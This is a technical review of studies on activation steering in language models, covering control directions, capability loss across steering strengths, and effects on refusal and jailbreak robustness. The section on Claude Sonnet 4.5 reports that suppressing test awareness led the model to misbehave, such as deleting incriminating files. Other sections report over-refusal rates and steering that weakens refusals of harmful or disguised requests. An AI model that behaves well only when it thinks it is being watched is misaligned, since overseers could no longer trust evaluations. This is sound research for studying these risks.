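All four scores rose when the user was wrong, so reporting only those cases would have made the steering look successful on every score. When the user was right, three of the four scores fell by between 0.13 and 0.29. Luo and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of at most 0.10, and they interpreted the pattern as general opposition to the user. The exception was the choice score in Qwen, but its gain did not come with more correct answers. The number of correct answers went from 51 to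 50 out of 64 when the user was wrong and stayed at 63 when the user was right.

The same pattern could also come from a vector that makes the model ignore the user. Suppose the correct answer scores 2 when the user gives no opinion, 1 when the user is wrong and 3 when the user is right. A vector that removes the user's influence would raise the wrong-user score to 2 and lower the right-user score to 2. A vector that makes the model oppose the user would push the right-user score below 2. Adding a third prompt for each fact, with no user opinion, would distinguish the two effects. In either case, the increase in the wrong-user score alone overstates how much more truthful the model has become.

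Human ratings of free answers gave a different picture. Three raters judged the steered and unsteered answers without knowing which was which.

| Change in the share of answers that state the correct fact | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points | +3.1 points |

By this measure, the DeepSeek vector corrected facts without making the model disagree with users who were right, and the Qwen vector did almost nothing. The scores had favoured Qwen, so which model seems to have a working truthfulness vector depends on whether the test uses the probabilities of prepared answers or what the model writes. The ratings cover only 64 facts per model, and nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit.

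Luo and colleagues also wanted to compare the free answers with those under all 960 controls for each model. The 246,528 responses were far too many for human raters, so they used Gemma-3-27B as an automatic judge and checked it against the human labels. They had required a macro-F1 of 0.80, a measure of agreement that weights every category equally, so a judge can't score high by getting only the common category right. The judge scored 0.56 overall and zero on one of the main categories. They therefore couldn't reliably compare the human-rated gain in DeepSeek with the full set of controls, and an unrelated direction might have produced some of that gain.

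On new data, 1,024 claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the vector again shifted the average score in the intended direction without reliably improving accuracy, this time by 0.37 in Qwen. Accuracy did not reliably improve in DeepSeek or Gemma-3-27B either, and in Gemma the average score moved 0.13 in the wrong direction.

### Vectors learned for another task

The most direct test of whether a steering vector's meaning matters is to compare it with a vector that has a different learned meaning. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using function vectors, which steer a model towards a task such as translation. They built each vector by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over 45 prompts that each demonstrated the task with ten examples. To test a vector, they shuffled the examples so that, for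 instance, "dog" was paired with the Spanish for "cat", and checked whether adding the vector restored the correct answer.

They measured how much each vector raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to an alternative. A value of 1 means the vector raised it as much as replacing the final token's activations, in every remaining layer, with those from the prompt with correct examples. All the vectors in the table had the same length within each model.

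| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the target task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| The prompt's own difference, correct minus shuffled | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average of such differences on other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the function vector for the target task worked. In Qwen, the function vector for another task worked at least as well, and so did the two directions taken from differences between correct and shuffled prompts. Those two directions also come from the target task, so the other task's vector is the only control of the three with the wrong meaning. The uncertainty intervals for the two function vectors in Qwen overlap widely (0.38 to 0.72 for the target task and 0.51 to 0.84 for the other). The Qwen results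 don't show that the other task's vector works better, but they give no reason to attribute the effect to the meaning of the target task's vector.

The length of the vectors may be part of the explanation. Shih and colleagues chose coefficients that steered strongly, which made the vectors 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. When they scaled the vectors down to that typical length, the effects fell to 0.01 and 0.02. The original vectors might have moved activations so far outside their usual range that the model favoured the correct answer for reasons that have little to do with the task. Directions matched by length may also have disturbed the model by different amounts overall. And since each model had a different task, the contrast between Qwen and Llama may come from the tasks or the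 layers rather than the models.

### When a random control has an effect of its own

Many studies use a single random direction as their control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues used one perpendicular to the steering vector, and it changed the target behaviour by itself. They asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, to write long stories, and steered it towards or away from social events, in which relations between characters change. At each steering strength, the model wrote 100 stories per condition, and the researchers measured the share of events that were social.

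| Change in the share of social events, in percentage points | Strength 8 | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards, compared with no steering | +3.6 | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Steering away, compared with no steering | −13.7 | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction, compared with no steering | −3.0 | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Steering towards, compared with the random direction | +6.7 | +23.7 | +33.9 |
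| Steering away, compared with the random direction | −10.6 | −17.8 | −24.9 |

At the two higher strengths, the steering vector clearly had a larger effect than the random direction. But the size of the measured effect depends on the baseline, and at strength 8 so does its statistical significance. The gain of 3.6 points over no steering was not significant, while the gain of 6.7 points over the random direction was. Nearly half of the 6.7 points comes from the random direction lowering the score.

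Jung and colleagues note that the result from one random direction is weak evidence about random directions in general. Another might have raised the share of social events. Testing several would show the average effect of disturbing the model and how much that effect varies. Reporting the unsteered result as well would show when a control direction has changed the result.

### A production model

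Developers can run such experiments on their own commercial models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with that model, describes one. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic steered it away from representations of being tested to see whether it would misbehave.

Some of the vectors were differences between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, often with a recognisable meaning. The controls were ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the other features. They are a stricter test than random directions in the full space, because each is something the model has learned to represent.

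The main test used 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80 percent of them and misbehaved in none. Every vector meant to suppress test awareness reduced these remarks. Some also produced misconduct, in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios, though for most vectors the rate was between 0 and 5 percent. The ten random features reduced the remarks by less and produced no misconduct. Anthropic takes this as evidence that a strong disturbance alone does not explain the misconduct.

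The evidence is suggestive but limited. With only ten controls, a vector that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, by the rule Luo and colleagues use. Anthropic equalized lengths only for the autoencoder features, so the comparison is less fair for the vectors from contrasting prompts. Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths case by case to get large effects without much degradation, and left out garbled transcripts.

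Comparison with random features also can't rule out that a vector combines test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that removing one removes the other. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features it used refer to good or bad conduct, but does not rule it out. In one transcript, the steered model deleted files without its usual reasoning, which Anthropic says might mean that steering had somewhat degraded its ability to reason.

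The effect also varied between tests. Misconduct rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. In longer simulated conversations, the strongest vectors increased troubling behaviour far more than any of the random features did.

According to gentic.news, a replication of the method on the open model GLM-5 casts doubt on using random or unrelated vectors as a neutral control. This is a second-hand summary and weaker evidence than the system card's figures.

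### Testing a direction before steering with it

Controls can also show that a supposed direction is an accident of the data before anyone steers with it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes a model's activations when it is about to give up a correct answer under pressure. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions, then faced objections from the user such as "Are you sure?" When their first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one in 42 and 43 percent of cases.

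A program that labeled responses by searching for the correct answer would have counted "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as a model standing by "Mars". This method missed 18 to 24 percentage points of the capitulations compared with grading by a language model. A steering vector built from its labels would have averaged many capitulations in with the responses where the model stood by its answer.

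Aamir and Bin Adil took the difference in mean activations between cases in which the model gave in and cases in which it held firm, within the same question. They measured how well this direction separated the two groups using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Chance is 0.5. In a pilot with 52 cases, the direction reached 0.81. But the activations had 1,536 dimensions, about 30 for every case, and with that many dimensions a difference in means can separate the cases it was computed from under almost any labelling.

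Holding out whole questions removed most of the apparent signal. In the pilot, the AUROC was 0.53 on questions not used to build the direction. With the full data, the best layer reached 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, below the minimum of 0.70 that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance. They also repeated the whole procedure 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question. These runs gave a threshold of 0.57 in Qwen, which the real direction barely exceeded, and 0.58 in Llama, which it did not reach.

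The same procedure detected whether the user had objected at all with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. That shows the method works, but an objection also changes the length and format of the prompt, which makes it much easier to detect than capitulation. The procedure could therefore have missed a weak capitulation direction. The test also covered only the last token of the prompt, in models smaller than those in most steering studies. The relevant information may lie in individual attention heads or appear only once the model starts to answer.

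Aamir and Bin Adil had decided in advance to steer only with a direction that passed their test, so they did no steering. Even a direction that passed might not have worked as a steering vector. Jung and colleagues could predict upcoming social events from Gemma-4-31B's activations about as well as from OLMo's. But in a pilot, steering Gemma in either direction made social events rarer at high strengths, and much of its text became incoherent.

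## Capability loss as steering strength rises

A steering vector can outperform every control direction at a given strength and still be of little use if it also makes the model noticeably worse at answering questions. Researchers therefore run strength sweeps, measuring the target behaviour and the model's general abilities at a series of coefficients to see how much ability the model loses as the intended change grows.

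### Running a sweep

The experimenter fixes the vector and the layer, picks several positive and negative coefficients, and runs the same target questions and the same capability questions at each. The series has to include zero, since a loss only means something relative to the unsteered model on the same questions with the same scoring. An invented sweep might look like this:

| Coefficient | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
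|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour (%) | 30 | 41 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| General-knowledge accuracy (%) | 58 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 60 |

Increasing the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 raises the target score by ten points and lowers accuracy by one point. Increasing it from 1 to 2 raises the target score by only five more points and lowers accuracy by four more. A paper that reported only the results at 2 would therefore make the vector look much more damaging than one that reported only the results at 1, where accuracy barely drops.

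Running both signs separates two kinds of loss. The average accuracy at 2 and −2 is 59 percent, six points below the unsteered model, and the model suffers that damage whichever way the vector points. Half the difference between the two is one point, which is the part that depends on direction. The whole accuracy row follows the formula

A(α) ≈ A(0) + bα − cα²

with b = 0.5 and c = 1.5.

Sweeping the coefficient in both directions can also reveal when an apparent improvement comes from capability loss. On a question with two options, a model too impaired to process the question picks each about half the time. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, therefore flags a setting as degraded when the rate of sycophantic choices falls to about 0.5 and the logit score approaches that of random vectors. If the unsteered model agreed with users 70 percent of the time,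 breaking it would look like a 20-point reduction in sycophancy. Reversing the coefficient would reveal the problem, because the rate would again fall towards 50 percent instead of rising.

Each accuracy figure also needs a confidence interval, and it should be a paired one. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 90 of 1,500 questions, turning 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right. The net change is zero, and its standard error is

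√90 / 1,500 ≈ 0.63 percentage points

so the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.2 points. An experimenter who ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate samples, each with an accuracy of 65 percent, would get an interval nearly three times as wide. Most of the variation between questions comes from some being harder than others, and pairing removes it.

### Why the cost speeds up

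Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of these curves for a simplified language model steered with a difference-in-means vector. For small coefficients, they find that the model's average loss rises by

ΔL(α) ≈ ½ α² Σ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

Here πⱼ is how often context j occurs. M is a score for each possible next token that compares its likelihood in contexts that express the target concept with its likelihood in contexts that don't. The more this score varies among the plausible next tokens, the greater the loss at a given coefficient. As with the KL divergence, doubling the coefficient quadruples the loss.

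The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Past a certain strength, each further increase does more damage and raises that probability less. The damage eventually levels off too. Models rescale their activations before each layer uses them, so a huge added vector outweighs everything else, and the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the predicted shapes on eleven models, measuring the loss on a million tokens of web text, and found the U-shape around zero in all of them and the plateau at large strengths. The S-curve for the target held less consistently. At some strengths, punctuation became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before the concept could dominate it.

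Their conclusion that steering always harms overall performance follows mathematically only for their idealised model, which has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly. No change can improve perfect predictions, so the slope at zero strength must be zero. A real model can have room for improvement in one direction, and then the coefficient b in the formula above is not zero. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found such cases when they tested many methods on two Gemma 2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Some weak interventions improved off-target scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. A small improvement on a benchmark at low strength may therefore be a real directional effect, though it is still off-target if the vector was meant to do something else.

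Capability can also fall very little as steering strength rises. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), MMLU accuracy fell as the coefficient grew in either direction, but only by 1 to 3 points over the whole range.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a steering strength in two steps. The experimenter finds the largest strength at which the model still produces sensible text, then searches below it for the one that gives the largest target effect while keeping the loss within a fixed limit.

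### Choosing a coefficient under a capability budget

Raj turned this idea into a full protocol and tested it on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The tests covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. For each behaviour, Raj used one set of questions to build the vector, another to tune the intervention and a third for the final test.

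Raj chose the steering layer solely by its effect on behaviour. Raj first scanned every layer at coefficients of 1 and −1 to find the most responsive region, then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 within a window of nine layers there and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. The chosen layer was between 11 and 16 for the three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 for Qwen, which has 28.

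Only then did capabilities enter. At the chosen layer, Raj measured accuracy on three protected benchmarks, using about 1,500 questions from each: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The rule was to take the coefficient with the largest behavioural effect for which, on every one of the three,

lower confidence bound of the accuracy change ≥ −ε

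where ε is the capability budget: 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj computed the bound by bootstrapping, which means drawing the questions again at random 10,000 times, with repeats, and recording how much the accuracy change varies. If no coefficient both helped and met the budget, the protocol chose zero and left the model unsteered.

Raj then froze each chosen operating point and tested it on new questions. A point passed if the lower bound on its behavioural effect was above zero and all three benchmarks again met the budget. Raj did not replace points that failed. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction at each budget.

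| Budget (points) | Steered settings chosen, out of 56 | Kept their behavioural effect | Met the budget on new questions | Survived both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages leave out the cases in which the protocol selected no steering. Across all 56 combinations, the 1-point budget produced a confirmed intervention only 16 percent of the time. Each row also has an easier pass mark than the one above, so the rise from top to bottom doesn't mean that stronger steering is more dependable.

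The behavioural effects held up on new questions. Across the 109 different steered settings that the protocol chose at any budget, the probability of the target answer shifted by an average of 0.125 on the tuning questions and 0.124 on the new ones. At the 1-point budget, nearly all the failures came from the capability tests.

### Why one point is so hard to meet

Much of that failure may have come from the lower bound rather than from steering. In the earlier example, steering changed 90 of 1,500 answers with no net loss, but the lower bound was −1.2 points, so the vector would fail a 1-point budget.

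Even a vector that changes the outcome on only 3 percent of questions, with no true effect on accuracy, would usually fail. On 1,500 questions, the lower bound lies about 0.88 points below the measured change, so the measured change must be no worse than −0.12 points to stay within a 1-point budget. Chance alone produces a worse result about 39 percent of the time. On the 1,172 new questions from ARC-Challenge, the vector fails about half the time. If the three results are independent, it passes all of them less than a fifth of the time. Under a 3-point budget, the same vector would almost never fail.

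Selection makes this worse because a coefficient that met the tight budget during tuning may have done so only on a lucky sample of questions, and may exceed it on new ones. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may reflect conservative bounds as well as real loss. Without such bounds, however, a rule based only on the measured change would accept harmful settings whenever the sample happened to understate the loss. Meeting a 1-point budget reliably requires more questions, and halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many.

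The protocol also misses some good settings. Raj fixed the layer before looking at capabilities, so a layer with a slightly weaker behavioural effect but a much smaller capability loss could not be selected. *Playing Devil's Advocate* selects the coefficient whose effect on one half of the questions is furthest from the average of ten random vectors, then fixes it for the test. It flags degraded settings but does not use the flag, or any other measure of capabilities, to choose the coefficient.

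Raj also compared the frozen settings with three kinds of control direction, using 20 of each kind per setting. Random vectors of the same length, label-shuffled vectors and random vectors matched by off-target KL all had average effects near zero. The steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the same-length random controls in about 96 percent of settings, of the label-shuffled controls in about 72 percent, and of the KL-matched controls in about 84 percent. The lower figure for shuffled vectors is expected, because they can retain much of the target direction.

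### Outside the protected benchmarks

A budget limits capability loss only on the tasks the experimenter measures. Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point budget and tested them on two tasks that weren't used to choose them.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test used only 64 problems, and the confidence interval was entirely below zero in only 14 of the 56 conditions. The other 42 intervals included zero, but with so few problems this is weak evidence that those settings were harmless. For example, if steering made the model fail 12 problems it had solved and solve 5 it had failed, accuracy would drop by 11 points, but the interval would run from about −23 to +1. The average over all conditions is better evidence of a general loss than any single condition, but the conditions are far from 56 independent tests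 because they share the same problems and four models.

The gap between GSM8K and the protected benchmarks may arise because a multiple-choice question takes one decision, while a mathematics problem takes a chain of them, with steering applied at every token. A model that gets each of ten steps right 99 percent of the time solves 90 percent of problems, but at 98 percent per step it solves 82 percent. A one-point loss per step, well within the budget, therefore lowers the share of problems solved by nearly nine points. Raj did not test this explanation.

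Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63 percent on average, and the increase had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative dose across the 56 conditions. The loss on GSM8K had a rank correlation of 0.57 with relative dose, but small samples add a lot of noise to that benchmark.

The behavioural effects carried over unevenly to free text. Raj had each model answer 24 prompts per behaviour without steering and with steering in both directions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, with the steering condition hidden.

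| Average score (0 to 4) | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended. Steering away from refusal reduced refusal, but steering towards it did not increase it. For hallucination, both directions raised the score by about the same amount, as a general disturbance would. All of these settings came from a search for the strongest effect on multiple-choice questions, and nobody had checked the grader against human ratings.

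For Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination had not ended after 4,096 tokens, even though the steering settings had been chosen under a 3-point budget. Raj removed the affected prompts from all three conditions before grading, so the table leaves out some of the worst output.

Changing the subject also weakened the effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and applied them to political questions, and vice versa. The effect kept the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

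### A refusal feature and its price

Researchers have also tested sparse autoencoder features at a range of steering strengths. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at EleutherAI and Microsoft (2024) looked for a feature that would make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped these candidates, holding each at a constant high value whatever the input, and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently.

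| Phi-3 Mini (%) | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Increasing the clamp from 10 to 12 raised refusal of harmful requests by another five points but lowered MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34. The clamp at 10 provides most of the safety gain, though it still reduces capability considerably. Anyone who compared only the unsteered model with the clamp at 12 would miss this and conclude that the feature makes the model safe but useless.

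Refusals don't explain the lower accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues never saw the steered model refuse a benchmark question, and accuracy fell even in subjects such as mathematics that have nothing to do with danger. On MMLU, the model picked C far more often than any other answer, which suggests that its predictions depended less on the question.

Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, as a control, also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases more than amplifying the refusal feature did. This suggests that much of the loss comes from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B lowered MMLU from 68.0 to 59.1 percent, so the loss was not specific to Phi-3 Mini.

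### Results from a single default strength

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's commercial tool, Auto Steer, at the strength Goodfire recommended. Auto Steer takes a plain-language request such as "be funny", finds autoencoder features that distinguish examples of the behaviour from other text, and sets their values. The researchers gave it 14 such requests and had two Llama models reason through 171 MMLU questions under each. For comparison, they put the same requests in the prompt. A language model graded behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

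| | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |

The headline figure for the smaller model, a fall from 66 to 46 percent, compares Auto Steer with prompting, which is a fair comparison for someone choosing between the two. The right measure of what steering did to the model is the fall from 64.1 to 46.3 percent for the smaller model and from 85.5 to 73.4 percent for the larger one.

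Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so some of the lost accuracy may be a failure to follow the format rather than a loss of knowledge. A user would have no usable answer in either case, but the damage to the model is different. The scoring rule also contributes to the reported correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy, because incoherent responses were the most likely to lack a marked answer. Sprejer and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence that steering disrupts the computation behind accurate reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

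The averages combine very different results. With the smaller model, steering for concise answers left accuracy at 60.8 percent, while steering for an educational style reduced it to 24.7 percent, about chance for four options. Prompting for the same styles did little or no harm on average, so the styles themselves are unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

Since the study tested only one steering strength, it can't establish the fundamental trade-off that Sprejer and colleagues describe. An average coherence of 2.24 suggests that, for the 8-billion-parameter model, the default strength is well into the range where coherence falls steeply, and a lower setting might have kept much of the behavioural gain. The larger model may be more robust, or the default may amount to weaker steering in that model. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their result still measures what a customer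 would have got without further tuning.

### Whole curves instead of chosen points

Steering methods are harder to compare when each has its own scale of strength. If each is tested at a single setting, the one applied more weakly will tend to look more specific. Yang and colleagues instead plotted the target effect against off-target harm at every strength for each of 23 methods. The targets were 500 concepts that a response could express, such as a topic or a writing style, and a language model graded how clearly each was present, from 0 to 2. Off-target harm was an equally weighted average of eleven measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, each scaled to its own range.

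Methods with stronger effects generally caused greater off-target losses. On either model, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused a greater overall loss. One of the strongest methods raised the concept score of the 9-billion-parameter model by 1.30 points, but the off-target measures worsened by an average of 12 percent of their range. Difference in means and other methods that need no training generally did worse than those that learn the intervention from examples. The overall loss weights all measures equally, but the ranking of methods varied between measures, so someone who cares only about mathematics might pick a different method.

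Yang and colleagues also applied the best strength found on English prompts to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For difference in means on the smaller Gemma model, the gain in concept score was about 0.31 in both cases. The loss of relevance to the user's instruction, again on a scale from 0 to 2, grew from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A strength that seems tolerable on one kind of prompt can therefore be too much on another, even when the gain in concept score is nearly the same.

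### Reading a disputed curve

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are difference-in-means directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. One use is preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it that trait, then removes it after training. They reported that this caused little to no loss of capability, as measured by MMLU.

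A reader disagreed, citing the plot for the evil trait. The reader estimated from it that a coefficient of 1.0 lowered the trait score from about 90 to about 50 percent, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58 to about 50 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so by these estimates the model lost about a quarter of its margin over chance. That setting would have exceeded even Raj's largest budget.

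Both descriptions could fit one curve, if accuracy stayed flat at low coefficients and fell at higher ones. It would then matter how much the trait had declined before accuracy began to fall. A summary such as "little loss" should therefore include the coefficient and both the trait and accuracy scores at that coefficient. The estimates come from reading a plot by eye, and the weight an eight-point gap deserves depends on how many questions were tested. Training on bad data can also lower MMLU on its own, so the drop due to steering should be measured against a model trained on the same data with a coefficient of zero. Comparison with the original model gives the combined drop from training and steering.

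### A tolerable range, and what it leaves out

*Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports one of the few sweeps of steering strength on a commercial model. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 autoencoder features related to social bias and political views, at factors from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Between −5 and 5, accuracy stayed close to the unsteered level for all 29 features. Beyond that range, it fell sharply, in some cases until the model became unusable.

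The researchers were surprised that the same range suited every feature. They tested only 29 features out of millions, so the range may not hold more widely. They also identified it from the shape of the curves, without a fixed budget. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which made the curves fluctuate around zero and could hide small losses.

Other behaviours still changed within this range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's score for gender bias by 10 percent and its score for age bias by 13 percent. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while steering with a feature about immigration changed it by 3.9 points. A sweep that tracked only MMLU and PubMedQA would have rated all of these settings acceptable.

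## Refusal, toxicity and tone in the answers of steered models

A steered model that keeps its benchmark accuracy may still change which requests it refuses, adopt another tone or drift off the subject. Multiple-choice tests rarely detect these changes, so researchers grade the model's full written answers. Most of the evidence concerns refusal.

### Refusal needs two rates

A model can refuse too little or too much, so experimenters measure how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, or false refusal. Tests for over-refusal often use requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

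The refusal rate for harmful requests can mislead when reported without the rate for harmless ones, and vice versa. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini at 10, refusals of harmful requests rose steeply, but refusals of harmless ones rose slightly more, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from 52.3 percentage points to 50.1. The model refused more often without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. At a clamp of 12, the gap was only 27.6 points.

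Many studies count harmful answers instead of refusals. The harmful-answer rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100 percent, because an answer can also be evasive, useless or garbled.

### Adversarial prompts as a third test

Both rates can look fine while the model becomes easier to manipulate. Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, present a harmful request in a form meant to get past a model's refusals. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore divide specificity into three parts:

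- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive steering.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives, such as refusing harmful requests after steering against over-refusal.
- Robustness specificity means that the related behaviour also survives under changed conditions, such as adversarial prompts.

Of twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two had checked control specificity and none had checked robustness.

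The table below covers five methods for steering chat models to refuse fewer harmless requests, each tested on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The version shown of each method included some protection for refusals of harmful requests. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 2, scored how harmful the answers were, and the safety score is 100 minus the harm score. Each cell gives the unsteered score and then the range of changes across the five methods, in points.

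| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

Safety under adversarial prompts fell in all twenty combinations of model and method. For the larger Llama model, the score fell by 19 to 30 points from 55. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a loss of 35 to 55 percent, which is relative to the starting score.

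The paper concludes that steering largely passes the general and control tests, which is fair for most combinations but not all. One method lowered the larger Llama model's safety on plain harmful requests by 10 points, and three methods lowered the smaller one's by 7 or 8. In Qwen, a vector trained directly on compliant answers reduced MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 percent and raised perplexity from about 4 to 16. With that same vector, safety fell by 5 points under adversarial prompts, the smallest loss of any vector, and rose by 5 points on plain harmful requests. Part of this result may come from damage to the model, since a model that can barely write is also less able to write harmful answers.

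Goyal and Daumé's choice of operating points probably favoured the control test. They picked the coefficient and position that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless-sounding requests and with harmful ones, so the choice depended on plain harmful requests but not on adversarial prompts.

The two tests can also give different results because the unsteered model refuses at different rates on each. Suppose a model gives every request a refusal score and refuses when the score is above zero. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 2 for plain harmful requests and 0 for adversarial ones. The unsteered model then refuses 98 percent of the plain requests and 50 percent of the adversarial ones. If steering lowers every score by 0.5, the rates become 93 and 31 percent. The same shift lowers the refusal rate by about 4 points on one test and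 19 on the other, because few plain requests had scores close to the threshold.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma became safer on plain requests but less safe under adversarial prompts. Goyal and Daumé found that in Qwen's activations, harmful requests in adversarial form lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also affect the disguised harmful ones. Their evidence is a plot of two principal components at one layer, so the account is plausible but untested.

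The published study also covers steering against faithfulness hallucinations, in which an answer departs from the source material the model was given. Steering again mostly preserved general abilities and related behaviour but failed the robustness test.

### Vectors built for harmless aims

A vector against over-refusal is meant to change refusal, so some spillover is unsurprising. Developers also steer for truthfulness, reasoning or output format, and *Steering Externalities* examines whether such benign steering makes a model less safe. The paper's February 2026 version used two vectors. One, whose training examples contained only harmless instructions, made the model more compliant. The other made it write in JSON.

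Both did their job. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from between 61 and 69 percent to between 69 and 81 percent, depending on the model, and the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests. But both also reduced refusals of harmful ones:

| Share of requests refused (%) | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, compliance vector | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, compliance vector | Harmful, JSON vector |
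|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 6 | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 1 | 85 | 53 | 70 |

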